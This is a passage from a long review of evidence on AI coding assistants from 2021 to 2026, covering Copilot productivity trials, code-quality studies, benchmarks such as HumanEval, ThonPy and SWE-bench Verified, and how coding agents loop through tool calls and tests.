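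Later data on other tools gives the same impression. Programmers accept only about one in ten of the completions JetBrains generates, and de Moor and colleagues calculated that the company could in theory skip close to 90% of them without changing the number accepted. Many completions never appeared on screen because, by the time the model finished, the programmer had typed something that no longer fitted. The researchers trained one small model to decide when to request a completion and another to hide those the programmer would probably reject.

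In live tests on Java, Python and Kotlin, the model that hid some suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33–48% in relative terms. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%, although the tests were too small to rule out chance as the cause. The acceptance rate rose because people saw fewer suggestions, and the model writing them did not change.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. On a sample balanced between acceptances and rejections, they predicted developers' decisions with 92% accuracy. Two of the most useful predictors were the editor version and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. If habit predicts acceptance this well, a 30% acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how often the code is right. GitHub had also come to doubt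 the measure by October 2025, when it announced a new completion model and reported a 20% rise in characters that users accepted and kept, alongside a 12% rise in the acceptance rate.

### Timing the work

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of whether Copilot saved time. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, GitHub and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hired 95 programmers in May and June 2022 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches and Stack Overflow. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The job paid from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

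The researchers' job advertisement called it a "routine engineering task", and the instructions asked for a "toy" server. It did not even have to handle a network connection. It only had to read the text of a request and return the text of a reply, with a status code that the instructions specified for each case. Leaving aside the request's headers, which participants also had to parse, a solution might look like this:

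```js
function respond(request) {
  const [method, path, version] = request.split("\n")[0].split(" ");
  if (!path || !version) return "HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request\n\n";
  if (method !== "GET") return "HTTP/1.1 405 Method Not Allowed\n\n";
  const file = "content" + path;
  if (!fs.existsSync(file)) return "HTTP/1.1 404 Not Found\n\n";
  const body = fs.readFileSync(file, "utf8");
  return `HTTP/1.1 200 OK\nContent-Length: ${Buffer.byteLength(body)}\n\n${body}`;
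}
```

Participants could see the twelve tests that their code had to pass, and a public standard defines the form of requests and replies. Such a well-specified task is close to the best case for a boilerplate generator.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. People often quote this as "55.8% faster", but by these times the Copilot group worked at more than twice the speed. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%. Four people took more than 300 minutes, all of them in the group without Copilot, but the result held when Peng and colleagues left them out. Participants with Copilot underestimated the gain, guessing on average that it had made them 35% more productive. Developers can also overestimate it. In 2025 METR, a research organisation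 that evaluates AI, found that experienced developers using newer tools felt faster but worked more slowly.

Not every small trial found a gain. In 2022, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman compared Copilot with Microsoft's older completion tool on short Python tasks. Most participants preferred Copilot, but they were neither quicker nor more successful with it, according to the summary in *Transforming Software Development* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Participants had trouble understanding and debugging its code.

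The largest trials took place inside companies, on people's ordinary work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run for their own purposes. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, and nobody had registered the analysis in advance. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams first and to the rest later. The main measure was how many pull requests developers completed each week. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before merging.

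Many developers ignored the offer. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up, and 30–40% of developers at the three companies never tried Copilot at all. A plain comparison of the two groups would therefore understate what Copilot did for the people who used it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by, in essence, a division:

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{difference in output between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share using Copilot}}$$

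This works if the offer makes no difference to people who don't take it up. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others. That comes to 22.2% for each additional user, which implies that the gap in use averaged about 18 percentage points. Both figures were well within the range of chance. The researchers then gave more weight to the weeks when the gap was widest, which made the estimate more precise:

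| Company | Developers | Period of the experiment | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July to Dec 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined, after exclusions | 4,867 | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, so the combined figure is compatible with anything from 6% to 46%. Accenture also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

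Cui and colleagues gave two reasons why the gain was smaller than in the web server trial. Some programming suits Copilot less well, and programming is only part of a developer's job. The second reason is a version of Brooks's limit. If some kinds of coding took up about 37% of working time, and Copilot cut that time by 55.8% without speeding up the rest of the job, output would rise by 26%. Given the margin of error, that share of working time could be anywhere from a tenth to over a half, so the calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

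At Microsoft, staff with less than the median tenure increased their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, and the others by 8–13%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger gain for newer staff would be expected if Copilot helped people in exploration mode by supplying what they didn't yet know. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites experiments in which such tools did not help junior developers and sometimes hindered them.

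### Whether the extra code was any good

At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that the approval rate for Copilot users' pull requests was about 10% higher in relative terms, with no sign of a decline on other measures of code quality. At Accenture, however, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, possibly because developers were accepting suggestions and building the program to test them.

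*Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* reports a trial that GitHub ran about two years after Copilot went on sale. GitHub recruited developers with at least five years of Python experience and received 202 valid submissions, 104 from developers who had Copilot and 98 from developers who did not. They did a routine task, writing the part of a restaurant-review web server that lets other programs request or submit data. Developers with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten of the unit tests that defined success.

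Twenty-five developers whose own code had passed every test then reviewed the work without knowing who had used Copilot. They rated the Copilot group's code slightly higher for readability, reliability, ease of maintenance and concision. The differences were 2.5–4.2% in the article's table, though its text gives 1–3%. They also found fewer "code errors" in the Copilot group's code, 4.6 per piece of work compared with 5.4. GitHub defined these as faults that make code harder to understand, such as unclear names, long lines and missing documentation, not mistakes that stop it from working. The trial is decent evidence that Copilot helped people finish a standard task correctly without making the code messier, but the advantage in style was too small to matter much.

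### Routine work against complex work

Unlike these trials, a study by Pandey and colleagues at the network equipment company Cisco compared routine work with harder work. In it, 26 Cisco engineers used Copilot in their normal work on large private programs and logged how long tasks took compared with similar tasks done without it. They could use Copilot's chat as well as its completions.

The engineers saved the most time on repetitive tasks, up to 60%. They saved about half the time on comments and documentation, about a third on unit tests, and about 26% on complex tasks, which required understanding a lot of code or changing many files. The average saving was around 35%.

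In one example from the study, Copilot easily added a button that resembled existing ones, and the standard behaviour for a "Cancel" button in a file window. When a button had to do something particular to Cisco's product, a developer had to step in. As the actions became more complicated and followed no existing pattern, Copilot's share of the work shrank to a small percentage. It could not take a description of a whole task and make the necessary changes across several files. It also sometimes wrote code that worked but was slower than necessary, for example by calling a slow function three times instead of saving the result.

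Even on complex tasks, the savings may have come largely from routine work. According to Pandey and colleagues, Copilot was best in this category at explaining and fixing errors reported by compilers and linters (programs that check code for mistakes and poor style). The engineers did not consider it a notable saving when Copilot wrote individual functions within a larger change.

These figures are internal estimates. Nobody assigned tasks at random, and the engineers decided which earlier tasks were similar. As the study went on, the engineers learned what Copilot was good at and used it only there, so the 26% is probably too high for complex work in general. The researchers also used a model of how engineers spend their time to estimate the total time saved on coding, which they put at 26–35% in the body of the paper and 33–36% in the abstract. Neither range includes designing the product,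 deciding on its requirements or coordinating with other teams.

*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, describes another study that found a similar pattern on a different kind of program. The study tested Copilot on code for creating, reading, updating and deleting records in an app, which programmers generally regard as boilerplate. Copilot reduced effort by about 70% for simple tasks and about 20% for more complex ones.

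Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* reports the least favourable result. Uplevel, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, compared 351 developers at its customers who had access to Copilot with 434 who did not. It used data from the first months of 2023, before the first group had Copilot, and the same months of 2024. Copilot made no meaningful difference to how many pull requests developers completed or how quickly, with the time per pull request falling by 1.7 minutes. Developers with access also had a 41% higher rate of bugs.

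Uplevel knew which developers had access to Copilot but not which ones used it, and this can hide gains among users. Early on at Microsoft, one of the three companies, a gain of perhaps 22% for users appeared as only 4% across everyone offered the tool. By 2024 more people were using Copilot, so the dilution was probably smaller, but Uplevel could still have missed a modest gain. The rise in bugs is hard to interpret because Uplevel did not assign access at random, although the groups were similar in job, working days and number of pull requests. Uplevel itself stated that its results were "not causal". *Does GenAI Improve Software Developer Productivity?* (Lang, 2024), Uplevel's announcement of the study, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that most teams had yet to find the most effective uses for such tools.

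If these tools mainly generate boilerplate, the savings should come mainly from routine work, and in percentage terms the savings were largest there. The largest reductions in time, 50% to 70%, were on a toy web server, documentation, repetitive edits and simple operations on records. Estimates for complex tasks were 20% to 26%, and those for developers' work as a whole range from no noticeable gain to about 25%.

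Complex work could still account for most of the hours saved. An engineer who spends 5 hours a week on repetitive coding and 20 on complex work would save 3 hours on the repetitive coding at 60% and 5.2 hours on the complex work at 26%. But if the 26% came mainly from help with compiler errors and unfamiliar syntax, as the Cisco engineers' accounts suggest, Copilot was still removing what Brooks called accidental work, which complex tasks also contain. In all of these studies, a person broke the problem into pieces, chose which to give to Copilot and decided whether the answer was right.

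## 2022 to 2024: harder tests on algorithms, altered tasks and whole repositories

Other researchers gave Copilot, or models like the one behind it, fixed tasks and checked the code, with no programmer choosing the tasks or repairing the answers. From 2022 to 2024, the tasks progressed from textbook exercises to real bugs in large projects.

### Textbook algorithms and student assignments

Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, first tested Copilot on classic algorithms from a widely used textbook, such as standard ways of sorting a list. They described each algorithm in their own words to make it harder for Copilot to reproduce a memorised answer. They asked for each one three times, collected up to ten suggestions each time, and repeated this 30 days later. A suggestion counted as correct only if it passed the tests and used the algorithm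 described, so calling Python's built-in sorting function did not count.

In the first trial, all of Copilot's suggestions for bubble sort, insertion sort and breadth-first search (a way of exploring a network layer by layer) were correct. Thirty days later, its suggestions for insertion sort and breadth-first search were again all correct, but those for bubble sort were all wrong. Averaged over all eight sorting algorithms, the share of correct suggestions fell from 45% to 17%. (The paper gives 51% and 35% because it leaves out algorithms for which Copilot got nothing right.) GitHub may have changed the model in between, or the difference may have come from randomness in how the model picks tokens. Either way, a dependable boilerplate generator should not fail at bubble sort, one of the most common programming exercises.

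One of the wrong answers shows how code can have the shape of an algorithm without its central idea. Quicksort picks one item from the list, puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then treats each side in the same way. Copilot once suggested a longer function that did the same as this one:

```python
def quick_sort(items):
    first_half = items[0::2]   # 1st, 3rd, 5th item and so on
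    second_half = items[1::2]  # 2nd, 4th, 6th item and so on
    return sorted(first_half) + sorted(second_half)
```

Like quicksort, the function splits the list, sorts both parts and joins them, but it splits by position instead of by size. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, it returns 3, 4, 1, 2.

Copilot did worst on a scheduling problem that involves finding the largest set of activities that do not overlap. When the researchers asked for the whole solution at once, Copilot gave no correct answer in either trial. When they asked for just one part, a class to hold an activity whose start and end times had to be whole numbers from 0 to 24, Copilot wrote the class but left out the checks on those times.

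The researchers then compared Copilot with students on five assignments from a Python course, for which they had 4,225 student submissions. They asked Copilot five times per assignment and took ten suggestions each time. The table gives the share that passed the tests.

| Assignment | Copilot, top suggestion | Copilot, all 50 suggestions | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where a number belongs in a sorted list | 60% | 36% | 57% |
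| Check whether a birthday is unique | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Remove repeated items from a list | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Sort people by age, oldest first | 0% | 14% | 54% |
| Find the *k* largest numbers | 100% | 76% | 79% |

The column for top suggestions rests on only five programs per assignment, so it is very rough.

Most of Copilot's failures came from details in the descriptions. The sorting assignment asked for a list in which "the older people are at the front". In 92% of its suggestions, Copilot put the youngest first, which is Python's default order. When the researchers replaced the phrase with "descending order", the share of correct suggestions rose from 14% to 79%. Copilot could write the code but often failed to recognize that the everyday phrase meant descending order.

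The assignment on the largest numbers told students not to use Python's `sort` and `sorted` functions. Most students obeyed, but all of Copilot's passing solutions used them. These solutions counted as correct because the tests checked only the output. If a teacher had enforced the ban, Copilot's score would have fallen from 76% to zero.

The birthday assignment asked for three separate functions, but Copilot put everything into one, so all 50 suggestions failed. When the researchers described the functions one at a time, Copilot got them right in 88%, 0% and 40% of attempts. It always failed on the second function because it misread birthdays such as "January", "1", taking the second item to be the month. Adding one example to the description raised that function's score to 91%. The original description never stated the order of the pair. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues assume that the lecturer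 had explained it to the students, in which case part of the students' lead came from having information that Copilot lacked.

Copilot's answers also varied much less than the students'. For the exercise on removing repeated items, the 22 correct programs in the students' sample had 21 different structures, while Copilot's 28 had only two. The exercise was short, so Copilot may just have kept finding the usual solution. Its wrong answers tended to be close to right, and an automatic repair tool fixed 95% of them, compared with 89% of the students'. The researchers concluded that Copilot was an asset to experts, who would notice such errors, and could be a liability to novices.

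### Python with one rule changed

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 87% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, about three times Codex's share two years earlier. The rise could mean that models had become better at solving problems, or better at writing Python the way people usually write it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing a rule. They argued that a model with a general method for a task should do about as well when the conditions are slightly unusual.

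For programming they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1, where Python counts from 0. MATLAB and R, two languages popular with scientists, also count from 1, so the rule is not exotic. In one experiment the models had to work out what a given program would print. This function does the same as one from the prompt:

```python
def add_evens(numbers):
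    total = 0
    for position in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[position] % 2 == 0:
            total += numbers[position]
    return total
```

It adds up the even numbers at odd-numbered positions. In the list 4, 88, only position 1 counts. That is the second item in Python, so the result is 88, but the first item in ThonPy, so the result is 4.

The researchers used 113 test cases in which Python and ThonPy give different results. When prompted to work step by step, GPT-4 predicted 73.5% of them correctly under Python's rule and 24.8% under ThonPy's. It could apply ThonPy's rule to very simple questions, such as which letter `"qrstu"[4]` picks out (`u` in Python, `t` in ThonPy), and got 91% of them right. It made mistakes when it had to keep applying the rule through a longer program. The other models often failed the simple questions too, so their low scores may only show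 that they had not understood the instruction.

In the other experiment, the models wrote code. The table gives the chance that a single attempt passed the tests on the 53 HumanEval problems whose standard solution stops working when positions are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

| Model | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.6% | 15.7% |
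| PaLM 2 | 29.2% | 7.4% |

This is the most direct evidence from the period that the models relied on familiar patterns. GPT-4's success rate fell by half after a change that a programmer could explain in one sentence. The remaining success is a problem for the boilerplate view, because a model that could only reproduce common Python would have scored close to zero in ThonPy, and GPT-4 reached 65% when it had ten attempts. Wu and colleagues thought that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, partly because the models that did better under the usual rule generally did better under the altered one.

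People also make mistakes when rules change. Programmers who move from Python to MATLAB tend to make off-by-one errors for a while, and nobody takes this as evidence that they cannot program. Wu and colleagues replied that people might do worse under time pressure but would succeed with enough time to think and revise. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it on people.

The paper's arithmetic results suggest that some of the models' trouble was also temporary. GPT-4 got 39% of two-digit additions in base 9 right, and 88% after seeing 16 worked examples, against nearly 100% in base 10. The researchers did not try worked examples for code. The models also could not run their programs, whereas a programmer who writes ThonPy and gets the wrong item back can see the mistake and correct it.

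The experiment is good evidence that the models of 2023 relied heavily on Python's usual rules, but weaker evidence that they could not have adapted. The drop was measured on those four models, and its size is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### How a memorised answer can pass for a solution

Moradi Dakhel et al. and Wu et al. both worried that contaminated training data could inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 40% of problems that are new to it, but has memorised the answers to 30 of a benchmark's 100 problems. It will get those 30 right and 28 of the remaining 70, for a score of 58%. Nothing in the 58 passing programs shows which ones the model worked out and which it had memorised.

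Benchmarks can become contaminated even when their designers are careful. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for HumanEval, but they published them almost two years before GPT-4 came out, so its 87% score may include some recall. Rewording the question does little to prevent this. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the sorting algorithms, but many public programs contain those algorithms, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether Copilot had memorised its answers.

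Changing a rule is a better defence because it makes a memorised solution wrong. It can also reveal a weakness that new problems would miss. Even on a problem it has never seen, a model may rely on habits that work only under the usual conditions, such as starting every count at 0. The drop in ThonPy could have come from memorised answers, such habits, or both.

*ComplexCodeEval* (Feng, Chong and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on code written before and after their training data was collected, using the date on which each file was created. It scored them with CodeBLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely generated code resembles the original. On code that the models could have seen in training, the average score was 1.2 points higher in Java and 3.1 points higher in Python. These differences are modest but not trivial, since the best model scored only 34 in Java. An average can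 also hide a few functions that a model reproduced almost exactly.

### From single functions to whole projects

ComplexCodeEval was another attempt to move beyond self-contained exercises like HumanEval's, whose reference solutions average nine lines. Feng and colleagues took 3,897 Java functions, averaging 32 lines, and 7,184 Python functions, averaging 38 lines, from more than 3,000 popular GitHub repositories. Each function had to use a well-known library, such as Django, which programmers use to build websites.

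Giving the models the surrounding file and the other functions that the code depended on raised their average CodeBLEU score by 71% in Java and 32% in Python, compared with a basic prompt. This supports Elhage's suspicion in 2021 that Copilot's weakness came partly from how little of a project it could see. But CodeBLEU measures how closely code resembles a reference solution, and Chen and colleagues had already found such scores to be a poor guide to whether code works.

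SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a GitHub issue reporting a fault or missing feature, which the project's maintainers had resolved with a pull request that included tests.

Here is an invented example on a very small scale. A project contains this function, which moves a date forward by some number of years:

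```python
def add_years(day, n):
    return day.replace(year=day.year + n)
```

A user reports that it crashes for 29 February 2024 when `n` is 1, because 2025 has no such day. A maintainer fixes the function and adds a test:

```python
def test_leap_day():
    assert add_years(date(2024, 2, 29), 1) == date(2025, 2, 28)
```

The benchmark turns this into a task by giving the model the project's code from just before the fix and the user's report, but not the new test. The model has to change the code, and its change counts as a solution if the new test, which failed before, now passes and the tests that already passed still do. In a real project the report may not mention `add_years`, and the model has to find the fault among hundreds of files.

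The example also shows how this kind of grading can be unfair. If the report mentions only the crash, returning 1 March 2025 would be as reasonable as returning 28 February, but it would fail the test. In 2024 OpenAI therefore released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from the original ones. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by a research group that runs the benchmark, 93 software developers took part in the checking, with three reviewing each task to make sure that the report was well specified and the tests were appropriate. Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

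In its own procedure, Epoch AI tells the model not to change the tests, because a model that reorganises the code might rename a function that the tests call. It also cuts off the internet and deletes any project history from after the date of the report, since that history contains the human solution. These steps stop the model from looking up the answer during the test, but it may still have memorised the answer in training, because all 12 projects are public.

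Jimenez and colleagues found that the best of the first models, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 2% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had changed. By early 2026 the best models solved nearly 80% of SWE-bench Verified.

Better models are only part of the reason. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the developers who checked the later set had removed vague and unfair ones. The test conditions also changed. Claude 2 had to write its whole change in one go, without running anything, while a model in Epoch AI's version can search the project, edit files, run commands and see the results until it has used about two million tokens of new text. After Epoch AI improved its tools and raised its limits in February 2026, it reran key models and their scores rose significantly.

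Contamination probably raised scores too, since OpenAI reported that same month that models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Even with all these deductions, a rise from under 5% to nearly 80% is hard to explain by better boilerplate. To fix a reported fault, a model has to find the cause in code that other people wrote and correct it without breaking anything else. The tasks are still well specified, though, because someone had already noticed and described the problem, and for SWE-bench Verified three developers had agreed that the description was clear enough to work from.

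### What newer models get wrong on the first try

Brahman and Mahoor (2026), in *CodeEval*, went back to short exercises and found that newer models still had weak spots. They wrote 602 Python problems in 24 categories and graded each as beginner, intermediate or advanced according to the features of Python that it required. One of the intermediate problems asks for a function that produces a running total, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3, 6. They kept the problems off ordinary web pages to limit contamination, and tested 15 models, none released after July 2025. These are the average scores for five of them:

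| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Concurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 82.8% | 73.9% |
| o3-mini | 92.1% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.1% | 83.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.9% | 77.5% | 58.9% | 35.2% |

The strongest models scored almost the same on beginner and intermediate problems, although Brahman and Mahoor describe a steady decline with complexity. Scores fell clearly at the advanced level, where 14 of the 15 models had their lowest score. The exception, a model from Cohere, failed most problems at every level.

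The scores are slightly inflated because each problem has only 2.4 tests on average, and a program that passes some of them gets partial credit. They are also not a very sensitive measure of progress, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of the five models, scored only about ten points below GPT-4.1 overall.

Concurrency, in which a program does several things at once, was among the hardest categories for nearly every model. The category has only 22 problems, so the margins of error are wide, about 17 percentage points either way for GPT-4.1, but the pattern is consistent across models. Concurrent code is hard for people too. Suppose two parts of a program each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both will write 6, and one addition is lost. Each part looks correct on its own and reads much like ordinary code for adding 1.

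These results do not contradict the high scores on SWE-bench Verified, because models work very differently in the two benchmarks. In CodeEval, each model had to write a complete program from a description, without examples or a chance to run the code, so the scores measure first drafts. Some of the failures were syntax errors, which an agent would discover as soon as it tried to run its code. Running the code helps less with the shared counter, because the two parts may not collide during the tests, and then every test passes despite the fault.

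## 2025: tools that run and correct their own code

Until 2025, a programmer who accepted code from Copilot had to run it, read any error message and decide what to change. That year GitHub released versions of Copilot that could do all of this. These coding agents run a language model in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so they can find some of their own mistakes.

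### From edits to assigned issues

On 6 February 2025 GitHub released Copilot Edits to everyone who used Copilot in VS Code. The user chose files and described a change, Copilot edited them, and the user ran the result. The same day GitHub opened a preview of agent mode, in which Copilot found the relevant files itself, proposed commands to run, read the errors and tried again.

Later that month, *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) described how the VS Code team was using agent mode. It reported that agent mode excelled in the smaller of the team's more than 200 repositories, but that reorganising code across many files in a large project such as VS Code itself remained "a tough challenge for any software engineering agent today".

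In April GitHub began offering agent mode to all VS Code users, with a choice of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Agent mode solved 56% of SWE-bench Verified with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nikolic's *Agent mode* (2025) recommended it for tasks with several steps or an unclear scope, and the older edit mode for well-defined tasks that needed a quick answer. This advice suggests that agent mode could do more than write boilerplate, which is usually well defined.

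On 19 May GitHub released a preview of the Copilot coding agent, which works outside the editor. It starts when a user assigns it a GitHub issue, as they might to a colleague. The agent sets up a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, and saves its changes to a draft pull request as it goes. When it finishes, it asks the user for a review, and it resumes work in response to comments on the pull request. The person who requested the work cannot approve it.

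GitHub claimed that the agent excelled at "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases", and suggested giving it work that was "time-consuming, but boring". Its advertising had moved from boilerplate code to whole tasks, though still tedious ones. Every paying subscriber got access on 25 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025). That month GitHub also previewed Copilot CLI, an agent for the terminal, where programmers type commands, and made it generally available in February 2026.

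Copilot can now take on work larger than a single issue. In October 2026 GitHub opened a preview of Projects in its Copilot app. The user describes a goal and adds context, such as several repositories, design drawings or meeting notes. Copilot then runs as many agents as the work needs and returns pull requests. It can also operate other programs on the user's computer with the user's permission. Subscribers on the higher plans can choose among the leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which GitHub added in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November.

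The summary of GitHub's current guide for developers, Liffen and Holleran's *Beyond code generation* (2026), is "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." The guide covers using Copilot to plan, review changes and investigate faults in running systems. In 2021, Nelson Elhage thought Copilot left similar parts of the job untouched.

### One bug fix, round by round

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness sends the model a text that begins with the task. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user's permission. It then adds the reply and the tool's result to the text and sends it all back. This repeats until the model replies that the task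 is complete.

Here is an invented example. A library's website displays book titles with this function:

```python
def display_title(text):
    return text.title()
```

A reader reports that one title appears as "The Handmaid'S Tale". Python's `title` capitalises every letter that follows a non-letter, such as an apostrophe. The project's only test for the function checks that `spider-man` becomes `Spider-Man`.

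In agent mode, as Nikolic describes it, the first text sent to the model contains the user's request, an outline of the project, some facts about the computer, and a description of each tool. The description of the tool for reading files, for instance, tells the model to specify which lines it wants. The work might then go like this:

| Round | What the model requests | What the harness sends back |
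|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for "title" | The names of two files, one with the function and one with its test |
| 2 | Read both files | Their contents |
| 3 | Change the function, and add a test for *The Handmaid's Tale* | Confirmation of the edits |
| 4 | Run the tests | One failure: expected `Spider-Man`, got `Spider-man` |
| 5 | Change the function again | Confirmation of the edit |
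| 6 | Run the tests | Both pass |
| 7 | Nothing, as the model declares the task complete | |

In round 3 the model split the text at the spaces and capitalised each piece:

```python
def display_title(text):
    return " ".join(word.capitalize() for word in text.split())
```

This fixes the reported title but breaks `Spider-Man`, because there is no space after the hyphen. The failed test puts the mistake into the text that the model reads next, and in round 5 it writes a version that treats an apostrophe as part of a word and a hyphen as a gap between words:

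```python
import re

def display_title(text):
    return re.sub(r"[A-Za-z]+('[A-Za-z]+)?",
                  lambda match: match.group().capitalize(), text)
```

Both tests pass, but the function now turns `flann o'brien` into `Flann O'brien`, where it used to produce `Flann O'Brien`. No test contains a surname like that, so the loop does not detect the mistake.

### How much a check is worth

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without checking, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

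Now suppose the agent runs a check after each step that detects every error, and it can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%, with the same model.

Real checks miss things. Let $p$ be the chance that one try is right and $c$ the chance that the check catches a wrong one. The agent tries again only when a try is wrong and the check notices, which has probability $r = (1-p)c$. With up to three tries, the chance of ending a step with a correct result is

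$$p\,(1 + r + r^2)$$

If the check catches half the errors, $r$ is 0.1 and the chance per step is 0.8 × 1.11, or 88.8%.

| Way of working | Each step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One try, no check | 80% | 11% |
| Up to three tries, check catches half the errors | 88.8% | 30% |
| Up to three tries, check catches nine in ten | 97.0% | 74% |
| Up to three tries, check catches every error | 99.2% | 92% |

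Extra tries do little to make up for a weak check. If the check catches half the errors, even unlimited tries would raise the chance of finishing the ten steps to only 31%, because the agent never goes back to an error it missed. This supports GitHub's remark about "well-tested codebases", since the project's tests are a large part of the check.

The calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that the tries are independent, so a second attempt has the same 80% chance as the first. An error message gives the model new information, which should make the next try better. But a model that gets a step wrong may get it wrong every time. In the extreme case, it always succeeds at four-fifths of steps and always fails at the rest, and then even a perfect check leaves the chance of finishing at 11%. Codex in 2021 was somewhere between that extreme and full independence, since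 ten tries at each problem solved far fewer problems than independent tries would have.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The calculation shows how an agent could finish long tasks, but it doesn't include the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR measured how long whole tasks took.

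METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed tasks that needed doing, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that competes with Copilot and has its own agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including Copilot's completions.

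One task was to repair a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!", "!" and "!" as three separate sentences. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the first version of the repair took 24 minutes.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and those with AI took 19% longer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results and the predictions compare like this:

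| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning researchers | 62 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the measured figure adjusts for that. Without the adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%.

METR also labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

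Inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help, the output was unreliable, and the projects were large and complex. The developers also knew the code extremely well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the model could read. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The samples behind these explanations are small, and the researchers present the explanations as suggestive.

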